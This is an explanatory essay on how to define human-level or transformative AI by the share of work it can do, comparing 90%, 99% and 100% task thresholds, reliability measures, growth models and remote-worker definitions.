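Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury, because technical advances can't make a machine eligible to do them. Todd also excludes tasks that are valuable largely because a human does them, such as some kinds of art.

If a definition excludes tasks reserved for people, reserving more tasks can raise the share that AI can do. Suppose AI can do 88 of 100 tasks, and a new law reserves four of the other 12 for people. The AI can now do 88 of 96, or about 92%, and passes a 90% threshold without having improved. Forecasters can prevent this by fixing the list of reserved tasks in advance.

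Custom is harder to define than law because a task reserved for people by custom today may not stay reserved. Cunningham considers the possibility that people will pay extra for human teachers or therapists even if they can't tell them from an AI. But over the past 200 years, people have mostly switched from local tailors and musicians to factory-made goods and recordings.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as making it feasible to do *all* economically valuable work with computers, though people may still do some "supplementary" work, which is not essential for growth to continue unhindered. Under this approach, therapy would still count among the tasks AI must be able to do. A judge could ask whether AI therapy helps patients as much as a human therapist does, without considering which one patients would choose.

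### Nine times in ten, or nine tasks in ten

Suppose a small firm has ten bookkeeping tasks, each of which takes a clerk four hours once a week. The owner is considering two AI systems, both with an average success rate of 90%. One, the erratic system, succeeds nine times in ten at every task. The other, the patchy system, always succeeds at nine of the tasks and always fails at the tenth, completing tax forms.

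The patchy system is easy to work with because the owner can pay somebody for four hours a week to do the tax forms and leave the rest to the AI. The erratic system also fails at one task in an average week, and only about 35% of weeks pass without a failure. The owner doesn't know which task failed, so somebody has to check everything. If each check takes an hour, checking and redoing the failed task take 14 hours a week instead of four.

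But the erratic system is better when mistakes are obvious. If the program stops with an error message, for example, the owner can run it again. Two attempts are enough 99% of the time, and three are enough 99.9% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. The patchy system will never complete the tax forms, no matter how many times the owner runs it.

| | Erratic system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
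| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success in three attempts, averaged over tasks | 99.9% | 90% |
| Chance that all three attempts succeed, averaged over tasks | 73% | 90% |
| Tasks on which it succeeds at least 90% of the time | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks on which it succeeds at least 99% of the time | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Only the last two rows matter for a task-share definition. The erratic system counts as able to do every task if the required success rate is 90%, but none if it is 99%. A definition therefore needs to specify the success rate required on each task as well as the share of tasks.

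A test that gives AI one attempt at each task cannot tell the two systems apart. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why by separating two sources of uncertainty in an average score. Suppose a test has *M* tasks, drawn at random from a larger pool, and the AI attempts each one *N* times. If *p* is its success rate on a given task, the variance of its average score is

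(variance of *p* between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*) / *M*.

For the erratic system, *p* is always 0.9, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.09/*N*. For the patchy system, *p* is either 1 or 0, so the first term is 0.09 and the second is zero. With one attempt per task, both come to 0.09/*M*. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is three percentage points for either system. With ten attempts per task, it falls to about one point for the erratic system and stays at three for the patchy one. The results for each task would also distinguish the two systems.

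Real AI systems show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks, which it divides into "go", "divert" and "stop" groups. Of the 13 agents, 11 never solved the same "divert" task three times, and the best agent did so on only 11% of them. Whenever GPT-6 Astra solved a "stop" task at all, it solved it all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the opposite. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also separates tasks that an agent solves only sometimes from those it never solves, and measures the share it solves on every run.

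No single success rate suits every task. A clerk who got one payroll in ten wrong would soon lose the job, but a copywriter whose clients reject one draft in ten may be doing well. One solution is to require AI to succeed at least as often as the median worker at the same task. The severity of failures also matters, since a missed tax payment is worse than a misfiled letter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors separately, not as one combined score, and setting minimum acceptable results before testing. Consistency can also matter for its own sake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that users lose trust in a system that approves a request on one attempt and denies it on the next.

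Verifying a high success rate takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. Doing that for all 18,796 entries in O\*NET would take more than five million attempts.

### Could do, or does

Most forecasters ask when work will be automatable rather than when employers will automate it. This keeps the forecast about the technology, because the date of actual automation also depends on licensing rules, trade unions, interest rates and how quickly small firms change their software. It also gives society earlier warning, and so more time to prepare before machines replace workers.

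Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read their contest's definition the other way, as requiring AI to be deployed at scale by 2043, because they thought the organizers were worried about the dangers of AI doing ordinary work in bulk. Their list of steps therefore includes building enough chips and power plants (46%), avoiding derailment by regulation (70%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%). Keeping only the four steps about algorithms, learning, running costs and robots raises their estimate from 0.4% to 2.3%. Dropping the running-costs step as well raises it to 14%. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a war could delay the invention of AI as well as its deployment. Even so, with the same beliefs about technology, they could answer "14%" or "less than 1%" depending on how they read the question.

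While people still hold the jobs, employment figures cannot show which work could be automated. Aguilera Briones criticizes economic definitions on these grounds, arguing that "feasibility not adoption" is hard to settle without deployment. A laboratory demonstration helps, but it may leave out problems, such as awkward customers and missing receipts, that make up much of the job.

A compromise is to count a task as automatable once AI has done it somewhere in practice. If a system that any firm can buy has run the payroll successfully at 50 ordinary businesses, payroll counts, even if a million other businesses still employ clerks. This test would miss some tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried to automate, so it would put human-level AI at a somewhat later date. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system and lets a majority of its panel decide, which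 guarantees an answer but makes it partly a matter of opinion.

### A definition with the gaps filled in

Aguilera Briones rated several kinds of AGI definition on how well they could settle a public dispute about whether AGI had arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter, used as the example of an economic definition, was rated "partial" on all five criteria. It compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, or how much supervision, time and money the AI may use. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise. But readers can check these gaps against the charter's one-sentence definition.

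The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that people talk about "strong AI", "transformative AI" or "AGI" without a standard way to define AI capabilities. He thinks the best concrete measure is probably the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that AI completes with a stated success rate. Economists can then ask what would happen if AI could do a one-month task, which is clearer than asking about AGI, though the answer still depends on which one-month tasks they mean.

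Vagueness makes forecasts hard to compare. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked several forecasters using one shared definition, under which most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans. It admitted that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely. Helen Toner argues that the differences between definitions would matter less if AI improved evenly, because AI would then meet them all at about the same time. Since its abilities are so uneven, it could meet some definitions much later than others.

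These are good criticisms of the usual wording, but forecasters can fill the gaps. A fully specified version might read:

> By the end of 2035, AI systems that any US business can buy are able to do at least 90% of the tasks in a named 2025 edition of O\*NET, weighted by the hours people spent on them in 2025. Different systems may do different tasks. A system is able to do a task if, using the same tools, it succeeds at least as often as the median person paid to do it in 2025 and makes serious errors no more often. It may have the instructions a new employee would get and one month of set-up. The cost per successfully completed task, including set-up, failed attempts and human checking, is no more than the cost of paying a person to do it in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Tasks that US law reserved for people in 2025 do not count. Judges with no financial interest in the outcome test a random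 sample of 500 tasks, drawn in proportion to hours.

Several of these choices are arbitrary. One month of set-up is no more correct than three, and a forecaster who cares about AI that can learn new work would want to require a single system. The judges would also need to measure how well people did each task in 2025, which nobody has done for most of the list. Aguilera Briones would ask who appoints the judges and who may change the rules, since companies could gain or lose a lot from the verdict.

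With 500 tasks, the test would still have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way near the 90% line, so a system that can do 88% of the work might pass and one that can do 92% might fail.

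## Why 90%, 99% and 100% are far apart

An AI system that does 90% of a bookkeeper's 40-hour week leaves four hours of work, and one that does 99% leaves 24 minutes. That nine-percentage-point increase removes nine-tenths of the work still left to people. An employer with 100 bookkeepers would need ten of them at 90% and one at 99%.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes a person an hour, and AI does 90 of them ten times faster. The project now takes 10 hours of human work and 9 hours of AI work. That makes 19 hours instead of 100, so the project goes about 5.3 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of equal-length tasks goes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

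1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In its original 1967 form, it described how much faster a program can run when many processors share the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work that people do with AI, where the novel part of the work sets the limit.

| Share of work AI does | Left to people, per 40-hour week | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
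|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 hours | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | Nothing | 10 | 1,000 | None |

If AI is only ten times faster than people, it hardly matters whether it does 99% of the work or all of it. But if it is a thousand times faster, doing the last 1% as well gets the whole job done about eleven times faster. People who expect very fast AI therefore have the most reason to care about the last few tasks.

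Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, output doubles in about 35 years, grows tenfold in about 116 and a hundredfold in about 233. So AI that did half of all work at unlimited speed would at most double output, equivalent to about 35 years of normal growth.

The formula assumes that the project needs every task, in fixed amounts. Applied to a whole economy, it also assumes that when AI takes over people's tasks, they move to the tasks that remain. If AI does all the paperwork for a building firm but the office staff cannot lay bricks, the firm builds no more houses than before.

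### A calculation for small changes

A well-known calculation makes the thresholds look much closer together. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. With a 90% cost saving, the estimated gain is 81% if AI affects 90% of tasks and 89% if it affects 99%.

The two formulas are closely related because doing a task ten times faster is much like cutting its cost by 90%. When Acemoglu's product is 81%, the work costs 19% of what it used to, so the same money buys 5.3 times as much, as in the bottleneck formula. In general, if the product is *x*, the bottleneck formula gives 1/(1 − *x*) and Acemoglu's method gives 1 + *x*.

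These are almost the same when *x* is small. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably automate 4.6% of tasks. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by a quarter, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 1.15% and the bottleneck formula 1.16%. If it instead automated 90% of tasks and cut their cost by 90%, the gains would be 81% and 426%.

Multiplying is a sensible shortcut when AI affects a small part of the economy, but a poor guide to the difference between 90% and 99%. Even for small changes, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula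 with a wider range of affected occupations.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. For example, if AI made research more productive, it might double productivity growth. The same objection applies to the bottleneck formula, which measures how much faster people get through today's work and leaves out anything AI might invent.

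### When plentiful work can replace scarce work

Customers can often get by with less of what is scarce and more of what is cheap. If AI made architects' drawings nearly free while bricklaying stayed expensive, clients might order cleverer designs that use fewer bricks. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), the percentage by which people increase their use of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If desk work became a hundred times cheaper relative to hand work, and customers then bought ten times as much of it relative to hand work, σ would be 0.5.

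If the elasticity is zero, customers buy the two kinds of work in fixed proportions whatever they cost, as the bottleneck formula assumes. If it is between zero and 1, they buy relatively more of the cheap work as its price falls, but that work's share of spending shrinks (the Baumol effect). If it is above 1, that share grows.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a ceiling for any elasticity below 1. The model is about AI research, but the algebra works for any large set of equally important tasks. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on the rest, total output can be at most

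(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could produce alone. With σ near zero, this gives the familiar 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. With σ at 0.3, the ceilings are about 27 and 720, and with σ at 0.5 they are 100 and 10,000. Some flexibility therefore makes the step from 90% to 99% *more* valuable. Only when the elasticity reaches 1 does the ceiling disappear, and then it disappears at 50% as well.

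The evidence mostly points to an elasticity below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. It cites a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and individual studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. In the paper's model, these are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because the capital–labour figure also includes firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines. The paper also notes that chips now hold tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen.

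This is decent evidence that tasks are complements, but it leaves the ceilings uncertain. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research, which would put the ceilings at about 370 and 134,000. The estimates also come from firms responding to ordinary changes in prices and wages, so nobody knows whether they would hold if AI made most kinds of work almost free.

The gains are much smaller if people cannot change occupations. With an elasticity of 0.2, unlimited free work in tasks that make up half of all spending on inputs would then add only 19% to output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones for replacing all cognitive labour.

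A low elasticity does give companies a reason to work on the tasks where AI is weakest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI as improving at a task as it gets more data. In that model, investment leans towards tasks with little data when tasks are complements, but flows to tasks AI already does well when tasks can replace each other easily enough. If real tasks are complements, the last 10% should at least attract a lot of money.

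### Whether the last task matters

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them limits total output. Their estimates suggest that extending machines to new tasks has contributed far more to past growth than improving them at old ones. They estimate that 87% of US business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines and workers.

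Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If automation continues as it has across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The infinity isn't a literal forecast, but it occurs only once machines have taken over the last weak links, so in this model automating 99% of tasks has a very different effect from automating 100%. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

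In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, progress can speed up without limit even though AI never does 100% of AI research. This requires the share left to humans to shrink fast enough and AI to get efficient enough at the tasks it already does. Each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% raises the maximum speedup by the same factor, so there is no special percentage at which runaway acceleration begins. Using recent data on AI progress, Tadepalli finds runaway acceleration in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, either of which could slow progress.

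The disagreement is partly about how the remaining work shrinks. If AI steadily masters the hard tasks, 100% is the last of many steps. But if machines can never do a few tasks that the economy needs in order to grow, those tasks limit growth. The percentage of tasks AI can do doesn't show whether the remaining ones are bottlenecks of this kind. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses Restrepo's definition, under which work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work also does, or when a little more of it becomes ever more valuable. The paper then assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, which is plausible for growing food but much less so for waiting at tables.

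### When people stop being scarce

So far we have assumed an unlimited supply of AI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider what happens when the supply of machines is limited too.

An economy might have ten machines for every worker, with each machine doing as much as a worker at any task it can do. As machines become able to do more tasks, employers spread them more thinly, while people concentrate on the tasks left. When machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%, every task gets the same amount of machine or human effort, so human labour is no longer scarcer than machine labour. If automation goes further, some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, and employers pay a worker no more than they would pay for a machine.

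With *K* machines and *L* workers, people stop being scarce when machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of the tasks. This threshold is 50% with one machine per worker, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. It is the same for any elasticity of substitution above zero.

Wages can fall well before then. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. Most of that drop happens by the time machines can do 90% of tasks. Once they can do 91%, the ability to automate more tasks doesn't raise output until somebody builds more machines.

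With unlimited machines, by contrast, the highest possible wage follows the same formula as Tadepalli's ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, wages could reach 100 times what they would be without automation when machines can do 90% of tasks, and 10,000 times at 99%. At 100% they collapse to the no-automation level, because no employer needs a person for anything. These multiples are fanciful, but they show how the last 1% could matter more to workers than all the automation before it. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover as investment catches up and people become scarce again.

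The machines in the model are abstract units, so "ten per worker" is an illustration and the 91% figure doesn't support a 90% threshold. The model does show that forecasting wages requires forecasting both what AI systems and robots will be able to do and how many of them people will build.

### From tasks to jobs

An employer can stop hiring for a job only when AI can do all of it. O\*NET lists an average of about 20 tasks per occupation. If AI can do 90% of tasks, and its ability to do each task is independent of its ability to do the others, the chance that it can do all 20 tasks in a job is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 99%, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To do every task in 90% of jobs, AI would need to be able to do about 99.5% of tasks.

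But AI's failures are not independent, because many tasks require the same abilities. An AI without a robot body fails at nearly everything a roofer's helper does, but at very little of what an actuary does. Suppose AI can do 98% of the tasks in desk jobs, which are 80% of all jobs, and 58% of the tasks in the rest. It can still do 90% of tasks overall, but it can do every task in about 53% of jobs instead of 12%.

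Failures can also cluster in a way that protects jobs. If AI is bad at one thing that nearly every job involves, such as calming an angry customer, it may do 95% of tasks but no whole job. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think checking AI's work will be this kind of task. They expect the cost of doing work to fall much faster than the cost of verifying it, so the time people have for checking will limit what AI is worth. They call the exact threshold of human parity moot, since human and machine minds are good at different things.

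The table shows how much the pattern of failures can matter for jobs of 20 equally common tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs fully covered if failures are spread as widely as possible | If failures are independent | If failures are in as few jobs as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | About 0.0001% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

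An AI that can do 90% of tasks could fully cover nine jobs in ten or none, depending on how the tasks it fails are spread across jobs. At 99%, it must fully cover at least 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson found earlier that machine learning could not completely take over any occupation, which is consistent with failures being spread widely. A forecaster interested in jobs should ask about them directly, or choose a threshold high enough that the spread of failures hardly matters.

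### Choosing a threshold

Fifty per cent is a threshold for large social change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define "transformative AI" as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, though they note that researchers have not agreed on the right level. They asked about 50% only for collections of narrow systems, because they did not think a single broadly capable system would be limited to half of human tasks. Society would certainly change a great deal if people had to find something else to do with half of all working hours. But output might only double, and people would still do the other half of the work, so it would be odd to call this human-level AI.

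People usually choose 90% so that a few odd exceptions don't decide whether AI counts as human-level. The exact figure seems to be more a convention than the result of an argument. Zhang and colleagues, for example, simply equated "almost all" with more than 90%. But 10% is a lot of exceptions, and could mean half a day a week in every job or every job in a tenth of the economy. If the only aim is to ignore the jobs of a few unusual craftspeople, 98% would work just as well.

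The 99% threshold has more to recommend it than being the next round number after 90%, which is all it looks like in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. If every job has 20 tasks, a threshold of 95% or below doesn't guarantee that AI can do even one whole job, while 99% guarantees that it can do at least four out of five. A 99% threshold still allows AI to fail at about 188 O\*NET entries, which should be enough for the odd exceptions. The main drawbacks are that the last 1% might contain a true bottleneck, and that verifying 99% takes far more testing than verifying 90%.

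At 100%, it no longer matters whether forecasters count entries, hours or wages, or how finely they divide the tasks, because every measure includes all of the work. All tasks also means all jobs. One argument for choosing 100% comes from Grace and colleagues, who say that AI would have profound social consequences if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively than people. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse at 100% however much people save and invest, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes at that point.

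But a single task that AI can't do can delay the 100% milestone, even if the task employs only 40 people and matters little to anyone else. The same concern applies at 99%. In the 2018 survey, 15 of the 164 people who completed it gave answers implying that AI would never do 99% of human tasks, while only six gave answers implying that narrow systems would never do 90%. Forecasters can exclude tasks reserved for humans, such as the work of judges and priests, but then 100% may lose its economic significance. Korinek and Suh find that enough reserved jobs could keep labor scarce and wages growing, even when machines could technically do every task.

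For a forecast about AI replacing human workers, 99% by hours is probably the best single threshold. Giving dates for both 90% and 99% would be better, because the time between them shows whether AI is getting through the hard tasks steadily or has got stuck. A high threshold also makes sense for a forecast about economic growth, because Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

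None of these thresholds is much use for predicting when AI becomes dangerous. As Jones points out, weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because the failure of one part can be enough to bring down a whole system. Somebody could hack the financial system with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, even if the AI could do none of the other tasks.

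## The remote-worker definition, and whether it is a lower bar

An AI without a robot body can't lay bricks or clean, so it fails a 90% threshold however well it does everything else. Remote-worker definitions avoid this problem by covering only work that people do through a computer. Forecasters often treat them as an easier milestone because they don't require robots. But most of these definitions count whole jobs instead of tasks, which can make them harder to meet than a task-share definition.

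### Versions of the definition

The 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* asked when AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". The wording came from a slide deck that Ajeya Cotra shared. Cotra called such systems "drop-in replacements" and said they would count whether or not they were deployed everywhere.

Counting only "current" remote jobs excludes the job of a bookkeeper who works in an office, even if nearly all of it could be done from home. The participants also spoke of "remotable" jobs, which would include it. That group is much larger, and its jobs may be harder for AI to do if employers keep people in the office because their work depends on talking to whoever is nearby.

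The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the idea popular. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected AI to turn from a tool into "drop-in remote worker replacements", experts who work beside people as colleagues. A summary by Oscar, a forum user, describes this as a substitute for a remote worker rather than a far smarter ChatGPT. An employer has to work out what to ask a chatbot and what to do with its answers, whereas a drop-in worker would need little more than an account, some documents and a manager. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that AI could not yet learn about its employer as a new hire does, think at length before answering, or use a computer as people do. AI companies have since released models that can do the last two.

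Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets a much higher standard in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which repeats a 2024 definition of "powerful AI". This AI has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including video, a mouse and a keyboard. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It works alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can run as millions of copies.

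A system could replace nearly every remote claims handler and still fall far short of Amodei's description of powerful AI, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn into something observers could check. By that paper's reading, powerful AI could automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. There would not be enough computing power for it to do all those jobs at once, but it could perhaps do more than a quarter of the remote white-collar work in the United States.

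In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". Knowledge work overlaps with remote work, but it also includes jobs done in person, such as teaching in a classroom. "Intelligent enough" is also a weaker condition than "drop-in", because Alexander allows for a separate period after AGI arrives to train the AI for a particular job, whereas a drop-in worker could already learn the job as a new employee does.

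Cotra has since described a stricter milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which the interviewer Rob Wiblin summarizes as systems that are better than the best humans at any task that can be done remotely on a computer.

| Version | Work covered | Share | Standard | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Timelines*, 2023 | Jobs that are now fully remote | 99% | Able to replace the worker | Ready to take over, though employers need not have adopted it |
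| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Remote work | None stated | Works as an expert colleague | Joins much as a new employee would |
| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Anything a person can do while working virtually | None stated | Better than the most capable humans | Works alone for days or weeks |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | Knowledge-work jobs | 90% | Intelligent enough to do the job | Training for particular jobs may come later |
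| Cotra's later milestone | Any remote computer task | 100% | Better than the best humans | None stated |

Choosing one of these definitions still leaves much to settle, as a question on the prediction market Manifold shows. The question, about when AI will be human-level "mentally, not physically", uses Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker as the test. The AI must be cheap or fast enough that it commonly makes more sense to use it than to hire a person. But its creator had not decided what fraction of remote workers this should apply to, and asked people not to trade until the rules were clearer. One reader posted criteria drafted by an AI model, which required a 90% success rate in at least three kinds of knowledge work. An AI that was excellent at writing copy, answering customers and analysing data might meet those criteria yet be useless in most remote jobs. Someone else suggested asking whether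 bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI.

### How much work people can do remotely

Remote work suits AI because everything the worker receives or produces can pass through a computer. Once a company has software that can do a remote job, it can run another copy if it has the computing power, whereas automating physical work also requires a machine for each worker replaced.

Those machines are hard to build. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long it will take to build them but agree that today's humanoid robots are of little use. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a large part of the problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a delicate object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need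 repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks robots' main limitation is more likely to be their brains, as it was for self-driving cars.

Remote-worker definitions also cover less than half of the economy. The best-known estimate comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who studied in 2020 how many Americans could work from home during the pandemic. They used surveys of working conditions to classify nearly 1,000 occupations from O\*NET. They counted a job as impossible to do at home if, for example, its workers hardly ever used email, mostly worked outdoors every day or dealt with violent people every week. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

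Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI looked at tasks instead. He had the language model GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of all tasks were remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Counting only the top three raised this to 18%.

The gap between 13% and 37% partly reflects different standards. In 2020 doctors saw patients by video and teachers taught from home, often because they could not have done the work otherwise. Barnett was asking what an AI with control of a computer might soon take over, so video appointments that were a poor substitute for an in-person examination were less relevant. Neither figure estimates how many jobs are *currently* fully remote, which is literally what the 2023 question is about.

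Barnett's 34% also treats all tasks as equally valuable, although remote work tends to pay more, as *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out. Weighting by wages would probably raise the share. But even at Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages, an AI that did every fully remote job and nothing else would not meet a 50% threshold, let alone one of 90%.

### Why whole jobs are harder

An AI that replaces a worker must also do the work that task lists leave out. A technical writer, for example, has to find out which engineer knows how a feature works, remember that the last manual confused customers, and learn about products that did not exist when they were hired.

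Long projects are harder than short ones because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each working day of making a mistake that ruins the project. It would finish a one-day project 99% of the time, but a six-month project of 125 working days only about 28% of the time. In *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI systems don't have to avoid all errors as long as they notice them and recover, and Cotra agreed. If the AI in the example caught and fixed nine in ten of its ruinous mistakes, it would finish the six-month project about 88% of the time.

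Learning on the job was a bigger worry. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah, yet they can build rockets and run companies. The AI of 2023 had nothing like this ability to learn unfamiliar things from a few examples. Cotra expected the first AI engineers to be more like grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. Training would give the AI a similar instinct for code, and it might be superb at coding but unable to pick up a very different skill quickly. Developers could partly make up for this by having the AI record lessons from its work and look them up later.

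Cotra thought that such an AI could still transform the economy by speeding up AI research, since developers could train it for that work. It would have much more trouble with 99% of remote jobs, because each employer has its own software, customers and unwritten rules, and most are less able than an AI company to train a model for their own needs. Ege Erdil, the most sceptical of the three, imagined AI that passed for human in casual conversation but that nobody could put to work in an ordinary job. Cotra considered this plausible, but expected that once AI met one sensible definition of AGI, it would meet the rest within a few years.

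The order in which skills arrive is also hard to predict. About a year later, Cotra said that AI had improved at programming tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as expected. But Cotra had also expected an AI assistant good enough to book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, and it hadn't. AI won't meet a definition that requires 99% of remote jobs until it has the skills that arrive last.

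### Neither definition implies the other

A small example shows how the two kinds of definition differ. Imagine an economy with 100 equally common jobs, each made up of 20 equally common tasks, for 2,000 tasks in all. Suppose 37 of the jobs are fully remote, as in Dingel and Neiman's estimate.

Suppose an economy has 100 jobs of 20 tasks each, and 37 of the jobs are remote. An AI that can do all the remote jobs and nothing else meets any remote-worker threshold, but it can do only 740 of the 2,000 tasks, or 37%. A second AI has an excellent robot body and can do every task except one in each remote job. It can do 1,963 tasks, or 98%, which passes a 90% threshold, but it can't do any remote job from start to finish.

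Raising the threshold to 99% of all tasks helps, but the AI could still fail at 20 tasks. If each belongs to a different remote job, it can do only 17 of the 37 remote jobs, or 46%. Guaranteeing 99% of remote jobs would require a threshold of about 99.98% of all tasks. An AI that can do 100% of tasks also meets the remote-worker definition, provided the task list includes the work of fitting tasks together, which real lists tend to leave out.

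A robot that can do everything except remote jobs is logically possible but seems unlikely. An AI that can't remember last month's decisions, for example, would presumably be a poor building-site manager as well as a poor technical writer. If robots continue to lag behind software, AI will probably meet most remote-worker definitions before it can do 90% of all tasks.

But even among remote jobs, requiring AI to do whole jobs raises the bar a lot. If AI can do 90% of remote tasks and its failures are independent, it can do only about 12% of jobs made up of 20 tasks. To do 99% of those jobs, it would need to do about 99.95% of the tasks. So an AI that can do 90% of what remote workers do could still be far from meeting the 2023 definition.

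### What automating only remote work would do to output

Barnett's main question was how much the US economy would grow if AI did all the remote work and people still did everything else. The answer depends on how easily plentiful remote work can replace scarce physical work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Barnett used a standard formula for output:

Y = (0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

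*R* is the amount of remote work and *N* the amount of other work, both relative to today. Barnett assumed that AI would multiply remote work by 100 to 1,000, which might take tens of billions of digital workers. Barnett also assumed that about half of the remote workers displaced by AI would move to other work, which would increase *N* by about a quarter.

Barnett considered a pessimistic case with σ = 0.5 and an optimistic one with σ = 10. The table adds three other values, using the same formula and assumptions.

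| σ | Output if remote work grows 100-fold | Output if remote work grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 (Barnett's pessimistic case) | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | About 240 times |
| 10 (Barnett's optimistic case) | 31 times | About 300 times |

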